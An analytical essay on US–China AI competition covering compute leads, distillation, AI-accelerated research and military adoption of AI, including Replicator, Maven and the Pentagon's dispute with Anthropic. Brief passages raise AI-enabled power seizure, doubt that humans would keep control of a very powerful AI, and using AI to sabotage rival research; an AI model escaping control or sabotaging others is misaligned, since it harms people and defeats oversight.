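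Distillation makes the gap in months between American and Chinese models a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If much of China's progress comes from copying, Chinese companies would quickly approach a leader that stopped but would find it harder to overtake it.

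Chinese companies that catch up to within a few months of the leader often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are examples. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A country with no AI company of its own can therefore run a model nearly as good as the leader's if it has enough chips.

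### How long a lead in compute lasts

A rival with fewer chips can reach the leader's present level by waiting for better methods. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. If the leader has R times as much compute as the rival, the rival can match the leader's present model after t years, where 6^t = R, so t = ln R / ln 6.

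For example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would need ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years, to reach the leader's current level. A rival with a third of the compute would need about seven months. The leader will have advanced by then, so the rival stays the same distance behind as long as the ratio of their compute doesn't change. A leader that goes from ten times the rival's compute to a hundred times only doubles its lead, to about 2.6 years.

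China has done better than this formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model of late 2025, took about a sixteenth of the compute used to train GPT-5. Under the formula, that gap would mean a lag of 18 months, but the usual lag has been about seven. Distillation probably accounts for some of the difference. The GPT-5 estimate is also speculative, and if it is too high, so is the predicted lag.

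In a March 2024 CNAS report, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s companies could train leading models with about 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and that better algorithms could make this equivalent to about a million times GPT-4's compute. Algorithms, which he had left off his list because nobody could control them, would therefore contribute a factor of about 1,000, as much as the added compute.

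The US lead may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead would still be much closer to the short leads in drone software than to the decades-long lead the United States had in guided bombs.

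### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these estimates assume that methods keep spreading and that people set the pace of research. If AI does the research, a lead of a few months might become permanent. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes a podcast in which Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI weapons to the Pentagon, makes this argument. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of them. But better AI helps to build better AI, so Brose thinks a country that falls behind may never catch up.

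Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of progress at the existing rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He also warned that the power that intelligence brings, together with the speed of progress, could allow a surprise seizure of power. By September 2026, he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and he called for companies to slow down.

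*Four Battlegrounds* barely considers this possibility. A 2023 book review on the forum LessWrong complained that Scharre seemed unwilling to extrapolate recent progress to jobs that AI could not yet do, and that he treated AI as a tool of war for the foreseeable future. The reviewer expected limits on chip sales to matter most three to five years out, and advances in basic AI technology to matter more after that. The criticism looks stronger now, since Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies.

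Faster research alone doesn't make a lead permanent. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and China reaches that level seven months after the United States. American progress speeds up first, then Chinese progress speeds up in the same way, and China is still seven months behind. The lead does become more valuable, however. A seven-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.8 times as much compute if methods improve sixfold a year, and about eight times as much if they improve 36-fold a year.

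To keep the lead for good, the United States would have to stop China from following the same path. It could use its better models to sabotage Chinese research, or keep its new methods secret. Secrecy may be easier once AI does the research, because fewer people need to know how the methods work. If a rival with a tenth of the compute gets only a threefold gain each year from better methods, it needs 2.1 years to match today's leader instead of 1.3. If secrecy worked, algorithms would be an input that a country can control, and Scharre's reason for leaving them out would no longer apply.

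Some critics think even a large lead in AI would matter less than Amodei expects. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small edge in AI models turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares today's worries to those of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He argues that people who say China would win if the United States slowed down are misreading what China can do.

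How cautious the United States can be also depends on the length of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With a lead of about seven months, one wait would use up between a quarter and a half of it if China did not slow down too.

China may not be trying to build the most advanced AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind the American ones and putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. This plan is sensible if AI improves steadily, but being a year or two behind could be disastrous if AI research speeds up sharply.

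## Institutions and the military use of AI

A country that gets an AI model late can still be the first to use it in war. Suppose the United States gets a model seven months before China but needs two years to put it into service, while China needs one. China would field it five months sooner. For this reason, Scharre includes institutions as the last of his four battlegrounds. In the 2023 interview with CFR, he said that finding the best ways to use a technology matters more than getting it first or even having the best version.

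In his 2026 essay, Scharre supports this with Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. If most enemies have similar weapons, something else must decide most wars. But an average is weak evidence about the rare war in which one side is far ahead.

### Britain's aircraft carriers

Scharre's main historical example is the airplane. The Wright brothers first flew in the United States in 1903, yet the American squadrons that fought in France in 1918 mostly flew French aircraft. By the Second World War all the great powers had airplanes, and having invented them gave the United States no meaningful edge. Britain had pioneered the aircraft carrier but had fallen behind the United States and Japan. Scharre blames bureaucratic and cultural disputes, especially the decision to put the Royal Air Force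 in charge of naval aviation.

The Royal Navy lost its air service to the new RAF in April 1918 and did not fully regain control of it until 1939. Most of the officers who knew how to fly from ships went too, so the navy of the 1930s had few senior aviators to argue for carriers. The US Navy kept its aircraft and created a separate bureau for them in 1921.

Naval historians broadly support Scharre on this point. In *American & British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941* (1999), Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles compare the two navies and credit the American success to years of trial and error involving the fleet, the aviation bureau and the Naval War College. In the late 1920s Joseph Reeves, who commanded the fleet's aircraft, raised the number of planes the small carrier *Langley* could operate from about a dozen to about 40. His crews parked aircraft on the deck behind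 a barrier instead of lowering each one into the hangar after it landed. The British continued to treat hangar size as the limit, and their carriers operated far fewer aircraft.

The RAF was only one cause. The historian Geoffrey Till also points to tight budgets and the war Britain expected to fight. British carriers would often be within reach of land-based bombers, so armored decks made sense even though they left room for fewer aircraft. Britain's early start also hurt it, because it spent the 1920s with several small or slow carriers while the Americans and Japanese converted huge unfinished warships into carriers.

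Scharre also writes that British aircraft technology was among the most advanced. This is true of the Spitfire but not of the aircraft on British carriers. Their main torpedo bomber, the Swordfish, was a biplane with a top speed of about 140 miles per hour. The RAF had given naval aircraft low priority, so poor institutional arrangements had led to poor technology too. This makes the example less clear-cut than Scharre suggests, because Britain no longer had equal technology by the time its methods were tested in war.

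### Horowitz and Ding on adoption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, offers a more general theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Work and Brimley cite in 20YY. He argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Expensive innovations that require little reorganization favor rich countries, while cheap ones that require a lot favor newcomers, which have fewer habits to break.

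Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major organizational change, and few countries have ever operated large ones. Suicide bombing costs very little, but it changes how a group recruits and fights. Horowitz finds that older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while many younger ones did. He judges how easily an organization can change by its age, its willingness to experiment and how narrowly it defines its purpose. These measures are sensible but much harder to assess than a price, and analysts may be tempted to call an organization flexible only after it has adapted.

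Small drones are cheap, but using them well requires new units, new training and new rules for sharing airspace. According to Horowitz's theory, such drones should favor militaries with fewer established units and practices to protect. Ukraine, which made its drone units a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, fits this prediction.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks at the whole economy rather than the military. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, most benefit the country that spreads them through the most industries, even if another country leads in inventing them. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories and pulled ahead. Ding has also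 found that China ranks much lower on measures of diffusion than of innovation.

Scharre and Ding agree on a good deal, including that AI is a general-purpose technology. They differ on whether the advantage comes from how a military is organized, as Scharre argues, or from how many competent engineers a country has, as Ding argues. A defense secretary can order a service to reorganize, but training many more engineers takes years. If Ding is right, an advantage in using AI would take longer to build than Scharre's account implies, and rivals would take longer to copy it.

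### The X-47B and Replicator

The US Navy had an early chance to change how its carriers fight. Scharre recounted in a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council that the Navy's experimental X-47B drone was the first aircraft to land itself on a carrier and the first to refuel autonomously in the air. The Navy meant it as a step towards a stealthy combat drone, but then retired it and chose to build a drone that refuels other aircraft.

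Scharre thinks the Navy chose a tanker drone because its pilots did not want a combat drone. Deck space is limited, so each combat drone would take the place of a crewed fighter, but few pilots mind losing the job of flying a tanker. In 2026 he wrote that the Navy had given up reach and striking power to save pilots' jobs. His explanation is plausible, but he is inferring a motive. The Navy also had a practical reason to want tankers, because its fighters were spending many of their flights refueling one another.

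The other services had their own objections to drones. The Army let enlisted soldiers fly them and welcomed automatic takeoff and landing, both of which the Air Force resisted. But the Army insisted on sending its operators to Iraq and Afghanistan, so about two-thirds of them were at home between deployments and not flying. Air Force crews flew missions in the same wars from bases in the United States and could fly year-round.

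In 2023 the Pentagon tried to move faster with Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reports that Replicator had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which had struggled against Russian jamming and cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

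Replicator, a program designed to get around the bureaucracy, ended up depending on it. Its leaders chose not to ask for a separate budget because they thought using the services' money would be quicker. But the services then insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of officers from each branch chose what to buy. Two offices shared the Switchblade purchase, one responsible for the aircraft and the other for the munition.

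The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to buying 340,000 drones by 2027. It has also had one clear success with LUCAS, an attack drone that SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The United States can evidently move quickly when the design already exists and the contract is small, but nobody yet knows whether SpektreWorks can build LUCAS in large numbers.

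### Steckler's eight bottlenecks

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, mostly using drones as his example.

| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models do about 30 percent worse on hardware small enough for a drone than in the lab |
| Culture | In 2016 the general in charge of Army aviation training opposed buying more drones because they would take away from crewed aircraft |
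| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone to pay for a better one |
| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, where weapons makers cannot use Chinese parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter, first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 |
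| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI software update, unsure about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | In Afghanistan in the late 2010s, pilots waited up to an hour for permission to strike |

The bottlenecks make one another worse, as Steckler saw firsthand. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said the mission success rate rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army still kept the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with drones. Steckler concludes that the military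 resists new methods but refuses to drop them once it has adopted them.

Steckler chose his cases to illustrate barriers, so they cannot show how often the military gets adoption right. He argues that a war for survival would remove much of the politics and paperwork, but would not produce batteries without Chinese materials or train thousands of units overnight. He also wants to keep some of the barriers, particularly testing, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main weapons-testing office by nearly three-quarters.

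Scharre told CFR a story that shows why testing matters. Engineers had trained an AI system to detect people by recording Marines walking around. They then asked the Marines to approach the system's robot from 300 meters away and reach it undetected. Two somersaulted the whole way, one crept along under a cardboard box, and another dressed himself in fir branches. All of them succeeded. The system had learned to recognize people walking, and an enemy has every reason to behave differently.

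### Maven and the dispute with Anthropic

Software has spread through the American military much faster than drones have. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and more than a million have used them. Its Maven system combines intelligence from many sources to help choose targets. A US intelligence official told a reporter that analysts once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised the number to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000, according to Steckler.

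The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, or about 340 a day, so by then the number of targets analysts could process probably did not limit the campaign. As Scharre points out, the United States still did not achieve its objectives. American forces had adopted AI before their enemy and used it on a large scale, but the faster targeting it allowed did not decide the war.

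The military quickly came to rely on Claude and then found it hard to stop using it. The Pentagon wanted to put the model to "any lawful use," while Anthropic wanted limits on its use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and allowed six months for a handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

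Less than two weeks later, the Pentagon was already allowing for exemptions. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a contracts lawyer who said most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. The Pentagon's AI chief then said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A federal judge struck down the ban in August, but the Pentagon kept applying it, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government won in September.

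Hegseth argued that a company should not be able to hold the military hostage, and commanders do have reason to worry about a tool whose maker can limit its use in a war. Scharre thinks the Pentagon did itself more harm by trying to coerce a supplier. More than 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and the military needs engineers like these.

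The Pentagon had also made itself vulnerable by relying on a single company. In May it raised the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, but it did not add the evaluators or lawyers to match, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon can now replace any one model more easily, but it has many more to check.

### China's military

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do not have to worry about open letters from engineers because, as Scharre notes, Chinese employees who protested against working with the government would go to jail. The PLA has also copied American reforms. It set up a small office in Shenzhen to buy commercial technology quickly, which Chinese commentators compared to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

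Chinese experts are less confident than this might suggest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts who wrote them complained of a shortage of good military data, inadequate testing, and sensors and networks that might fail in a war. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has much less combat data than the US military.

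The PLA's command culture may be a bigger problem. For years official Chinese military media have criticized the "five incapables," a slogan about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected many such self-criticisms. An officer with these failings may rely heavily on an AI system and be unable to tell when it is wrong. Corruption has also reached procurement. Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department before becoming defense minister, lost his post in 2023, and the Communist Party later expelled him for bribery.

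Still, this evidence calls for caution, because the PLA publishes self-criticism partly to push its officers to improve, and a Chinese analyst who read only Steckler might conclude that the Americans were hopeless. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), Branko Ruzic argues that shortages push America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than America's well-funded procurement allows. This can happen, but many poor militaries remain weak. Both countries have serious problems, and there is no good evidence that either has a clear institutional advantage in AI.

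### Copying methods

If one of them did gain such an advantage, a war could soon reveal it to rivals. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries never really know what will work until they fight. A country with better methods may not know it has them, and its rivals have little reason to copy them, until fighting shows everyone what works.

Seeing a new way of fighting succeed does not always persuade commanders to adopt it. In 1943, three years after German tanks had overrun France, the general who commanded the US Army's ground forces was still arguing that the campaign was an aberration and that tanks should support the infantry. According to Steckler, Ukraine's top commanders at first resisted both small piloted attack drones and fiber-optic drones, which gave Russia an early advantage. They relented because they would otherwise have lost more territory. Ukraine also cut its approval time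 for new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks.

An old method can also fail once the enemy has the same weapon. In *Disruptive Change in Warfare* (2015), Scharre told the Senate that British troops had used early machine guns to conquer much of Africa, where their opponents had none. At the Somme in 1916, the Germans had machine guns too, and about 20,000 British soldiers died in one day. The British had known about the weapon for decades but had not worked out how to attack an army that had it.

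The history of aircraft carriers suggests how long a lead in methods can last. During the Second World War the Royal Navy took up the American practice of parking aircraft on deck, and in the 1950s the Americans adopted the British angled flight deck. Allied navies that already had carriers and trained crews could copy each other within a few years. China did not commission its first carrier until 2012, although the basic methods had been public for more than half a century, because it also needed the ships, the pilots and years of practice.

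Military AI probably falls somewhere between these cases. A military that obtains software like Maven can get part of the method with it, in the form of a ready-made way of sorting targets, but teaching commanders when to distrust the software takes much longer. The first side to do this well might keep an advantage for years in peacetime. In a long war, its enemy would have a strong reason to learn and an example to learn from, but in a short war the enemy might not have time. The first F-16 fighters reached Ukraine 15 months after the United States agreed in May 2023 to let it have them, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could use them to much effect.
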